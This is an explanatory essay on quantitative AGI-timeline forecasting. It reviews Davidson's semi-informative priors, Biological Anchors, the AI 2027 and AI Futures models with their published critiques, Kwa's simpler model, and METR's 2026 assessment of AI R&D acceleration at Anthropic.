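*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, keeps the structure of Laplace's rule but replaces the 50%. It defines AGI as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

Laplace's rule works as if the forecaster had seen one success and one failure before the first real trial. Davidson keeps the one imaginary success and adds more imaginary failures. If the chance of success on the first trial is p = 1/300, there is one success among 300 imaginary trials, and after n real failures there is one among 300 + n. The chance for the next trial is therefore

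1/(1/p + n)

Laplace's rule is the special case p = 1/2. With p = 1/300 and 64 years of failure, the chance of success in 2021 is 1/364. The chance of failure in all 16 years from 2021 through 2036 is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379, so the chance of success by the end of 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%.

In this case the 64 failures lower the estimate only slightly. Without them, the chance of success over 16 years would be 16/315, or 5.1%. A first-trial probability of 1/300 means even odds of success within 299 years, so 64 failures in a row are not very surprising. Davidson concludes that 64 years without success cannot justify a chance much below 5% for 2036. Someone with a lower estimate must have believed from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

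The forecast then depends almost entirely on p, which Davidson estimates from four reference classes. For technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build, he lists 11 successes with a median of 75 years. Because this list leaves out failures, he gives both an optimistic and a conservative reading. He uses the technologies that such fields were pursuing in 2020 to set a ceiling on p, because applying a higher p to ten of them would predict an implausible number of successes per decade. The other two classes are developments that transformed work and society, of which he counts at most two, and well-known mathematical conjectures.

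| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI, 2021–2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies a field set out to build, optimistic reading | 1/50 | 12% |
| Technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 9% |
| Developments that transformed society | below 1/130 | below 8% |
| Mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6% |
| Technologies a field set out to build, conservative reading | 1/300 | 4% |

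Of the four arguments, the one based on conjectures has the best data but is the least relevant to AGI. Davidson calls all four fairly weak and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300.

The starting year matters less than one might expect. People have tried to automate their work since ancient times, but technology hardly changed in most of those years. When Davidson weights each year since 5000 BC by how much technology advanced, the whole period before 1956 counts as 139 trials, and including it reduces the 4.2% to 3.1%. Counting every year equally as a failure would reduce it to 0.2%.

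### Years, researchers or computing power

A year of AI research in 2020 involved far more people and machines than a year in 1960, so Davidson also counts trials in two other ways. In one, a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. He assumes each 1% increase in research raises the level of the technology by a fixed percentage, and that each such step has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

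He assumes the 1/300 applies to a typical field, where research grows by 4.3% a year, and estimates that AI research grows by 11% a year. A year of AI research then contains about 2.5 times as many 1% steps as a year in a typical field. The 64 failed years count as 159 and the next 16 as 40, which gives a probability of 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

In the other, a trial is a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. To set the chance per trial, Davidson uses an OpenAI finding that better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for a standard image-recognition result 44-fold in seven years. That is about 5.5 halvings in a period when total research roughly doubled, so he treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing power.

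In round numbers, his assumptions imply a 50% chance of AGI after 91 doublings, of which 59 had happened by 2020. If the largest training run by 2036 costs $100 million, there will be 11 more doublings, and the chance of AGI by then is 11/(91 + 59 + 11), or 7%. If it costs $100 billion, there will be about 21 more, and the chance is 13%. Adding estimates based on the computation in human brains and in evolution brings his central figure for this method to 15%.

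Davidson combined the three methods, giving each an initial weight of 30% and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built. Because AGI hadn't been built by 2020, Bayes' rule then reduces the weight of any version that had made it likely by then. For example, if p = 1/10 and p = 1/100 start with equal weight, their weights after 64 years without AGI are 17% and 83%.

His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. The low end assumes p = 1/1000, gives no weight to computing power, and gives 20% weight to AGI being impossible. The high end assumes p = 1/100 and puts most of the weight on a start date of 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, so most of the failures are not counted. He says he chose the weights by intuition.

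### Evidence that the prior leaves out

Such a rule uses only two facts from the history of AI, the amount of effort so far and the absence of AGI. It treats a field that has nearly succeeded the same as one that has achieved nothing. Davidson lists this among the framework's weaknesses and concedes that, for some people, the most important evidence is how close AGI is and how fast it is approaching. He says he left this evidence out on purpose. He asks what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly reports on the field's inputs and on whether AGI existed. The answer is a starting point, which a forecaster should then update on all the other evidence.

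Some critics also reject the starting point. In a LessWrong comment on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to the framework, one reader called the approach useless because no event in AI research corresponds to a "first trial". This is a fair description of research, where later steps build on earlier ones. But Davidson also tried models in which several steps have to succeed in sequence. These models made AGI much less likely in the early decades, but after about 50 years they gave yearly chances within a factor of two of those from the simple rule. That result depends on holding the chance of success in the first 100 years fixed and assuming nothing about how many steps remain.

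A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* argued for earlier dates. If the number of people interested in AI timing grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of them live during the last doubling, so a randomly chosen one should expect AGI within about one doubling. At 11% growth a year, that is under seven years. But someone making this argument in 1990 would also have expected AGI within seven years, and it did not arrive.

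Events since 2021 have made the main objection stronger. In 2021 Davidson thought his near-term figures were too high because they left out evidence that AI systems were still far from matching people at running a company or doing scientific research. As a simple correction, he suggested assuming that AGI would not arrive by 2025, which lowers his central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. In the simplest case, with p = 1/300 and yearly trials, six more failed trials by the end of 2026 reduce the chance for 2036 from 16/379 to 10/379, or 2.6%. The rule's forecast kept falling between March 2023 and September 2026, while the time horizon of the best AI systems rose from under four minutes to about a working week.

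Counting computing power gives a different result. CeSIA reports that the computing power behind leading models has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2010, or about two doublings a year. At that pace, the six years to the end of 2026 contain 12 doublings, more than all 16 years contain in the $100 million case. Another ten years at the same pace would add 21 doublings, making the chance 21/(91 + 59 + 12 + 21), or about 11%. If the pace halves, the chance is 6%.

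One of the brain-based estimates has also been partly tested. It gave a 50% chance of AGI by the time a system's development used as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years, which Davidson took to be about 10^24 operations. Google's language model PaLM used 2.5 times that, according to Steinhardt's notes, and was not AGI.

To use today's AI capabilities to update the prior, a forecaster needs a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely those capabilities are if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. A ratio of 10 raises the 2.6% to 21%, and a ratio of 100 raises it to 73%. Nobody has measured this ratio, and choosing it matters more than most of the choices in the report. Someone who starts from the 11% instead also risks counting evidence twice, since companies buy so much computing power partly because of what earlier systems could do.

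Davidson says his framework is less useful where forecasters can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving, as they can for the number of transistors on a chip. In 2021 AI had no widely accepted measure of that kind. METR's time horizon is now a candidate, and those who accept it as a measure of the distance to AGI have little need for the prior. However, the best systems still do worse on tasks that require judgement, and nobody has a comparable trend line for those tasks. Davidson later built a structural model around computing power, which uses more of the available evidence but needs many more assumptions.

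## How much detail does a model of AI progress need?

In 1999 the futurist Ray Kurzweil forecast human-level AI from two numbers, as Erdil recounts in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025). He estimated that a human brain performs about 10^16 operations per second and used Moore's law (the steady fall in the price of computing power) to predict that machines would match it in 2029. Later structural models have had as many as 33 parameters. An extra parameter can represent a cause that a simpler model leaves out, but forecasters have to estimate its value, and for AI they often have to guess.

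### Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* (2020) was the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s. Its target was transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution, though most readers have taken the result as a date for AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective, describes the core of the method as simple division. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations. If AGI takes N operations, and effective compute grows g-fold a year, the wait in years is

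ln(N / 10^23) / ln g

Nobody knew N, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses from biology (the anchors). Some start from the computation in a human brain and give a larger N if the AI has to plan over weeks or years instead of seconds. Another is the computation in all animal brains over all of evolution. She counted only nematode worms for this anchor because the other animals added too little to matter.

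The growth rate g is a product of three factors: how fast spending rises, how fast computing power gets cheaper, and how fast algorithms improve. For the third, Cotra relied mainly on the image-recognition study that Davidson also used. The study retrained six models from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the 2012 one, and found that the computing power needed halved about every 16 months, which is a 1.7-fold improvement a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, roughly 1.3-fold a year, because many researchers had worked directly on that one benchmark, whereas transformative AI might need advances on several separate problems. She wrote that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model. Her median forecast was in the early 2050s.

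In 2025 John Crox compared these inputs, and those of a later model by Davidson, with data that Epoch AI had since collected. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were nearly right about spending and the price of computing power, and the growth in the length of training runs, which they left out, added only a little. But algorithms improved threefold a year instead of the 1.3-fold they expected, which accounts for about three quarters of the total error on a logarithmic scale. Cotra's downward adjustment explains less than a third of the error about algorithms. Even the study's unadjusted rate of 1.7 would have been far too low, because image recognition was an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the gains that came easily.

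Effective compute takes 1.8 years to increase tenfold if it grows 3.6-fold a year, and just under one year if it grows 10.7-fold a year. If AGI needs 10^12 times the effective compute of GPT-3, the formula gives a date of 2042 at the slower rate and 2032 at the faster one.

Davidson's model (2023) added a feedback loop. It divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as effective compute grows. This speeds up the research, which in turn raises effective compute. According to the retrospective, the loop moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox reran the model with Epoch's growth rates, the date moved to 2030, so correcting the inputs made a bigger difference than adding the loop.

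The anchors in Cotra's report attracted most of the criticism but had little effect on its forecast. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain that plans over hours to days, leaves the forecast almost unchanged. The report was therefore most detailed where detail had little effect, and it based the number that mattered most on six data points. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed at the time that the whole forecast might depend on one or two rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that the forecast was overconfident because Cotra had entered algorithmic progress and the fall in computing prices as single fixed values. The forecast gave a probability of less than 10% to a date as early as the median of a typical forecast today.

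The retrospective treats the rerun as a success for the method because its AGI date of 2030 matches current opinion. This is weaker support than it may seem, because AGI has not arrived and the people who hold those opinions have seen the same growth in computing power.

### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

A brain-based model needs no data on what AI can do today. Erdil, writing for Epoch in March 2025, considers this an advantage over extrapolating from present capabilities. He cites a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could do. The table omits question answering, programming, mathematics and image generation, which had become some of the most important uses by 2025. Someone extrapolating from it would have predicted improvements in the listed abilities but not the new ones.

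Erdil sees the same mistake in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu of how much AI will add to economic output over ten years. About 20% of tasks, measured by wages, are exposed to language models, and automation would pay for itself on 23% of those, so it affects 4.6% of tasks. If it cuts labour costs by 30%, and labour is half of the total cost, those tasks become 15% cheaper, which raises their productivity by about 18% (1/0.85). The whole economy then gains 4.6% × 18%, or 0.8% (Acemoglu's own figure is 0.7%). Each input describes AI systems that existed when Acemoglu wrote. If AI learned enough new tasks to triple the exposed share, the same formula would give 2.4%.

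For tasks that AI cannot do at all, Erdil compares AI with the human brain. Developers can already match the brain's computing power and the amount of data a person learns from, so they lack only a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found that algorithm using at most 10^45 operations, a limit Erdil takes from thermodynamics. He estimates that AI developers have so far used between 10^26 and 10^30 operations in total and will have used a thousand times more by 2030. If the total needed to find such an algorithm is equally likely to fall within any factor of ten between 10^30 and 10^45, the chance of reaching it by 2030 is 3/15, or 20%. Starting the range at 10^26 instead gives 3/19, or 16%. He halves the 20% because the model may be wrong, but says the true chance is probably well above 10% because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

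The even spread over factors of ten is a convention for representing ignorance, like the priors in Davidson's earlier work, and the upper limit is almost as arbitrary. Lowering it from 10^45 to 10^40 raises the 20% to 30%. Erdil's criticism of extrapolation is stronger than the alternative. He also limits that criticism himself, since he thinks trends are often the better guide to how fast AI will improve at things it already does passably. One of those things is coding, which is where the next generation of models of AI progress started.

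### The AI 2027 timelines model

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, forecast when AI companies would have a superhuman coder, an AI that does all the coding their best engineers do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two models started with METR's 80% time horizon at 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months, then extended the trend until the horizon reached a threshold. One forecaster, Eli Lifland, set the threshold at ten years, and the other, Nikola Jurkovic, set it at a month and a half. Each gave about a 40% probability to exponential growth and about 40% to superexponential growth in which every doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The model then shortened the resulting time to account for AI speeding up AI research.

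The superexponential curve has the equation

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

where H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ the first doubling time and α the reduction per doubling. With α = 0.1 the exponent is −6.58. After 22.5 months the horizon is 24 hours, compared with 8 hours for a constant doubling time. After 40.5 months it is about 950,000 hours, compared with 128. At 45 months, or T₀/α, the bracket reaches zero and the horizon is infinite.

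In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal pointed out that neither the starting horizon nor the threshold appears in T₀/α, so an AI that could only manage nanosecond-long tasks would still reach an infinite horizon in 45 months. When a reader changed the starting value to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026. Lifland and his co-authors replied that nobody should change the starting horizon alone. They argued that less capable AIs have longer doubling times, so a far shorter starting horizon would come with a far longer doubling time and shift the whole curve to the right. This makes the curve coherent but doesn't justify the 10% figure, which the original model treated as certain.

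Titotal found little support for superexponential growth in general. METR's recent data showed a speed-up, but many kinds of curve speed up. The forecasters had also suggested that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be easier than going from one-hour to one-week tasks. Titotal doubted this for language models, which have far fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from. In reply, the forecasters admitted that their reasoning had been underdeveloped, but said they should have given superexponential growth more weight. They argued that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has no finite time horizon, so the trend must bend upwards at some point. They added that long tasks depend on planning and correcting mistakes, skills which carry over from one long task to another. Neither argument shows when the trend would bend. Lifland guessed that the bend would become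 substantial for tasks of weeks to months, and the best AI systems had only just reached a week in late 2026.

The critic was plainly right on another point. When run backwards, the model implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022 because of help from AI, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of this speed-up was 3% to 30%. The cause was a bug. The code interpolated the speed-up factor on a logarithmic scale, but Lifland had meant to interpolate the factor minus one. Halfway between a present speed-up of 1.1 and a final one of 8.5, the code gave √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06, while the intended formula gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87. Fixing the bug moved the median forecast nine months later.

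titotal also drew six curves, each of which someone could defend as a fit to METR's data, and read off when each would reach the two forecasters' thresholds.

| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* superexponential, Jurkovic's values | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
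| Growth rate that rises slowly | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 10 hours | never | never |

The forecasters agreed with this point and said it could have appeared on their own blog. The first two curves have since failed. They required an 80% horizon of a month and a half by mid-2026, but Claude Mythos Preview's was about four hours that April. The horizon was 15 minutes in February 2025, so it had doubled four times, or once every three and a half months. That matches the 2024–2025 rate on the third line, although METR changed its tasks between the two measurements.

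The second, more elaborate model did no better when examined. It first fitted an S-curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but the curve's ceiling was a guess, and the simulation used dates the forecasters had entered by hand. The forecasters answered that adjusting a fit by judgement is legitimate, then dropped the curve fit from their next model. They apologised for a widely shared graph of the *AI 2027* trend that neither model had produced.

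Titotal and the forecasters also disagreed more fundamentally about whether such models are worth publishing. METR's chart had 11 data points, and titotal, who counted nine parameters in the simpler model, thought that nobody should base life decisions on it. The forecasters replied that people have to make those decisions anyway, such as whether to spend years at law school, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. The later corrections give both sides some support. Those from titotal and another critic, together with a few small ones from the forecasters, moved the simpler model's median from August 2027 to November 2029, so the original date had been far less solid than the graphs suggested. However, the critics could find the errors only because the forecasters had published the code, and they could not have checked an intuition in the same way.

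### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the same group replaced these models with the one in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which has three stages. In the first, AI automates coding until it reaches the Automated Coder milestone. In the second, AI improves at research taste until it reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone. In the third, AI research proceeds without people, and the model tracks how quickly AI improves itself. Thomas Kwa counted 33 parameters in this model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

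With Lifland's median values, the new model forecast the superhuman coder for December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the old model with superexponential growth. New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon, account for about one year of the five-year difference. Slower growth in computing power and staff accounts for another. A third year comes from including the computing power that research needs for experiments, as well as labour. The remaining two come from a smaller effect of AI on research before full automation, partly because the old model left out diminishing returns. In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast for ever, even though each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

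In this case more detail fixed identifiable mistakes, but the forecasters still had to use judgement. Lifland moved the model's median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for errors he had not found and for possible shortages of training data. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose parameter values gave 2029, added a year.

The larger model kept the weakness that titotal had criticized, though it now treated the parameter as uncertain. The 10% reduction became the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which is the effective compute needed for one doubling of the time horizon divided by the amount needed for the previous doubling. Going from GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes to three working years takes about 14 doublings. Suppose the first requires one unit of effective compute on a logarithmic scale. If every doubling requires the same amount, the total is 14 units. If each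 needs 8% less than the last, the total is 8.6, and if each needs 5% more, it is 19.6. The later units also take longer to gain, because computing power in the model grows more slowly after this decade. Kwa reports that changing this parameter alone can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo found that assuming purely exponential growth moved his own date from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 if he also used a recent doubling time of about four months.

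METR's data cannot determine the value. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project adopted faster doubling times in response to new measurements, and Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The new data supported a steeper trend line but could not show how that line would bend at horizons of months or years.

### Eight parameters

Kwa concluded that time horizon was too poorly defined to determine that parameter and built a model without it. He describes it as based on the AI Futures Model and says that it took him about 15 hours. It has two equations:

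S′(t) = R(t) × S^(1−β), where R(t) = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

f(t) = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

The first gives the rate at which AI software improves, and the second gives the share of AI research that AI can do. The symbols mean:

- S is the efficiency of AI software, and S′ is its rate of improvement.
- C is computing power, so C × S is effective compute.
- L is the amount of human research labour.
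- f is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI has automated.
- R is research output.
- α and ζ measure how strongly research output responds to labour and to computing power.
- β measures how much harder software becomes to improve as it gets better.
- E is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of the tasks (Kwa writes it E_hac).
- v is how quickly automation rises with effective compute.
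- σ is the S-shaped logistic function from the formula for the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The term L/(1 − f) is Amdahl's law, the rule from computer engineering that the part of a job nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole. If a project takes 100 hours and AI does half of it in almost no time, people still need 50 hours for the rest, so the project goes twice as fast. Automating 90% makes it 10 times as fast, and automating 99% makes it 100 times as fast. Going from 98% to 99% doubles the speed, because it halves the work left for people.

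A 100-fold increase in effective labour raises research output only about 2.6-fold (100^0.21) if α is 0.21 and ζ is 0.69, which are near the middle of Kwa's ranges. Experiments still need computing power, and increasing it raises output more than the same proportional increase in labour. Improvements also get harder to find. If β is 0.65, then once software is ten times as efficient, keeping it improving at the same percentage rate takes 4.5 times as much research (10^0.65).

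METR's note lists three deliberately conservative assumptions:

- Time horizons do not grow superexponentially. The model starts instead from software efficiency that improves fivefold a year.
- AI never automates all of AI research. The fraction f approaches 100% without reaching it, whereas in the AI Futures Model the curve for coding heads for 105% by default, so AI automates the last coding task at a definite level of capability.
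- Plentiful AI work on automated tasks cannot make up for a shortage of human work on the others. The AI Futures Model allows a little of this substitution.

One simplification makes the forecast dates earlier. In the first equation, research output grows without limit if computing power does, even with a fixed staff, while the AI Futures Model limits output in that case. Kwa expects the difference to matter little, because the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period.

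He based his parameter values on educated guesses, other models and what people in the field told him.

| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Improvement in software efficiency, January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Fraction automated (f), January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Labour's share of the exponents, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Sum of the exponents, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
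| Human labour (L) | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Computing power (C) | grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then ever more slowly |

He then drew each uncertain input independently at random and ran the model many times. The median date for 99% automation of AI research was 2032 (given as "late 2032" in one place in the note and "mid-2032" in another). In most runs, research output by 2035 was 300 to 3,000 times its present level.

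A high β and a high 1/v (slow automation) delayed the date most. The other parameters had modest effects, and the labour share made little difference because labour and computing power were both growing fast. Even with β at 0.9, the median was 2034. Slow automation pushed the median into 2036 only when 1/v was above 3.6. At 3.6, raising automation from 50% to 73% takes 37 times as much effective compute (e^3.6). Kwa concludes that a date after 2036 would need both slow automation and a high β.

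The second equation explains most of this. In Kwa's model uplift is 1/(1 − f), and rearranging the equation gives

uplift − 1 = f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v

so uplift minus one grows exponentially whenever effective compute does. In early 2026 effective compute grows 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6). With 1/v in the middle of its range, uplift minus one then doubles every 9.2 months. If AI had automated 37.5% of research in January 2026, uplift was 1.6. Automating 99% means an uplift of 100, and going from 0.6 to 99 takes 7.4 doublings, which ends in September 2031. The full simulation has growth in computing power that slows, research that gets harder and AI that speeds it up. These effects partly cancel out, and its median comes only about a year later. At the two ends of Kwa's range for 1/v, the short calculation gives the turn of 2029 and May 2034.

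The calculation also shows the limits of his sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each input matters only within the range he chose. His range for the fraction already automated corresponds to an uplift of 1.33 to 2, and it moves the date by 15 months. Published measurements of coding uplift vary much more. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April 2026 survey. The short calculation gives September 2034 with an uplift of 1.04 and November 2029 with an uplift of 4. Coding is only part of AI research, so neither measurement is exactly the input the model needs, but the five-year gap suggests that present uplift matters more than the analysis implies.

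Kwa would have liked to test the model on data from before 2026. He doubts that anyone can, because the model's main effect is the automation of AI research, and hardly any of that research was automated before 2025.

### Uplift and revenue as anchors

By August 2026, the builders of the larger model had reached a similar view of time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added two other ways to estimate the effective compute required, one by extrapolating coding uplift and the other by extrapolating revenue.

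The introductory model for the uplift method has three parameters and assumes that uplift minus one keeps doubling at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. If the present uplift is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported, the date is around the end of September 2027. If it is 1.2, the date is May 2029.

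The doubling time has a weak empirical basis. Uplift in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one grew 12-fold, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to three and a half months because the later survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of the long-run trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it again out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. The two surveys are hard to compare because the first figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean.

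They assume that the leading AI company's annual revenue rises exponentially with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index, which has been rising by about 15 points a year. They expect slower growth soon, so they use revenue growth of five- to sevenfold a year. A cruder version in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* had extrapolated revenue directly. At 4.1-fold growth a year, $20 billion at the end of 2025 becomes $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, in six years. No fast-growing technology sector has ever done that. Revenue has the advantage that accountants measure it, but it isn't clear what level of revenue would count as AGI.

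The time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project found this surprising and somewhat encouraging. Kokotajlo said he had guessed the parameters without first working out the results. According to a footnote, the forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before he chose his uplift parameters. The methods differ in how they set the effective compute an Automated Coder needs, but all three use the same model to calculate when a company will have that much. If that model is wrong about future computing power or algorithmic progress, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction.

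The August update also made a conventional assumption explicit. Until then, the forecasters had not agreed on whether their dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. They decided that the dates would now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible.

### When two models agree

Kwa's result was close to that of the AI Futures Model, which he took as a sign that that model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification. He also suggested that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

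The comparison shows that some of the detail is unnecessary. Kwa removed 25 parameters, the time horizon and the separate treatment of research taste, and still got a date in the early 2030s. A smaller model also relies on fewer guesses that could be wrong, but it may leave out something important. Statisticians call this the bias-variance trade-off.

It is much weaker evidence that the parts they share are correct. Kwa took the general structure from the larger model and chose his computing-power series after 2030 to approximate that model's series. Both models use an S-curve to relate automation to effective compute. The three-parameter uplift model overlaps with them too, since it is Kwa's second equation with effective compute growing at a constant rate. However, Kokotajlo's doubling time of 5 months is at the fast end of the 4.9 to 13.6 months that Kwa's ranges imply.

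Suppose each of two models typically misses the true date by four years. If their errors are independent, their dates typically differ by 5.7 years, so close agreement would be surprising, and averaging the dates reduces the typical error to 2.8 years. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the dates typically differ by only 1.8 years, even when both are badly wrong, and averaging only reduces the typical error to 3.9 years.

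Cotra's and Davidson's models both put AGI in the 2040s or 2050s, and both used the same estimate of algorithmic progress, which was less than half the true rate. Because they shared this estimate, the mistake could not be found by comparing the two models. Crox found it by checking the estimate against new data.

The match between Kwa's model and the larger one is also partly luck, because they agree best when their assumptions differ on superexponential growth, the parameter that matters most in the larger model. Kwa ruled out such growth. When Kokotajlo did the same in the larger model, its date for the Automated Coder moved to 2034, about two years after Kwa's date for 99% automation, a more demanding milestone.

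Sharing a model does not guarantee agreement either. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. In the forum discussion of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader noted that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for a later milestone had not converged, and Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. Their dates differ because they put different guesses into the same equations and then adjust the results differently. In November 2026, a new estimate of just one input, how much AI already speeds up AI research, led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues to move all their forecasts for the Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

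## What happened when steady growth and benchmark scores were put to the test?

That estimate came from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. They concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had until late 2025. If so, forecasters who assumed a constant rate of progress were wrong. That month the technology writer Ramez Naam also challenged the convention of treating benchmarks as a stand-in for real work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he used data from OpenAI and Google on how often AI agents complete the tasks that the companies' researchers give them.

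### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces METR's list of what they saw. It includes the scores of unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff numbers, surveys, counts of code written and spending on AI agents. METR's staff also interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic held back a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

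METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures the speed of progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by a LessWrong user, gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies that the earlier trend was about 15.

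METR's staff think that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Their range is wider than the confidence interval because the interval reflects only the scatter of the scores around the trend lines, while their range also allows for the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing. The AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, so it may overstate gains on other work. METR also sees reasons to think Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal rate was 18 points a year instead of 15, for example, the acceleration would be a factor of 1.6. On the other hand, some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the AECI has at times risen more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.

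The acceleration figure of 1.9 depends partly on models that the public cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* names three of them, Models 2, 3 and 4, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the technical document for an earlier release, Claude Haiku 5.5, gave an acceleration of 1.7, and METR got a higher figure because it added the newer models. thezvi concedes that, with public models alone, someone could argue that progress stepped up once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and that the rate otherwise stayed the same.

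Kinniment and colleagues tested public models, which may be why time horizons still seemed to grow steadily in the same month. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If AECI points are worth about the same, 15 points a year would mean a doubling every four months, and 29 points a year one every two months. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months is much closer to the slower rate.

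Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic used its right to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*, the missing parts include estimates of the acceleration in training, the split of progress between computing power, data and algorithms, forecasts for future models, and the analysis of several bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

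METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. For outsiders, its conclusion is therefore closer to expert testimony than to a measurement. METR also reports that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to fit the evidence together. According to AP, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

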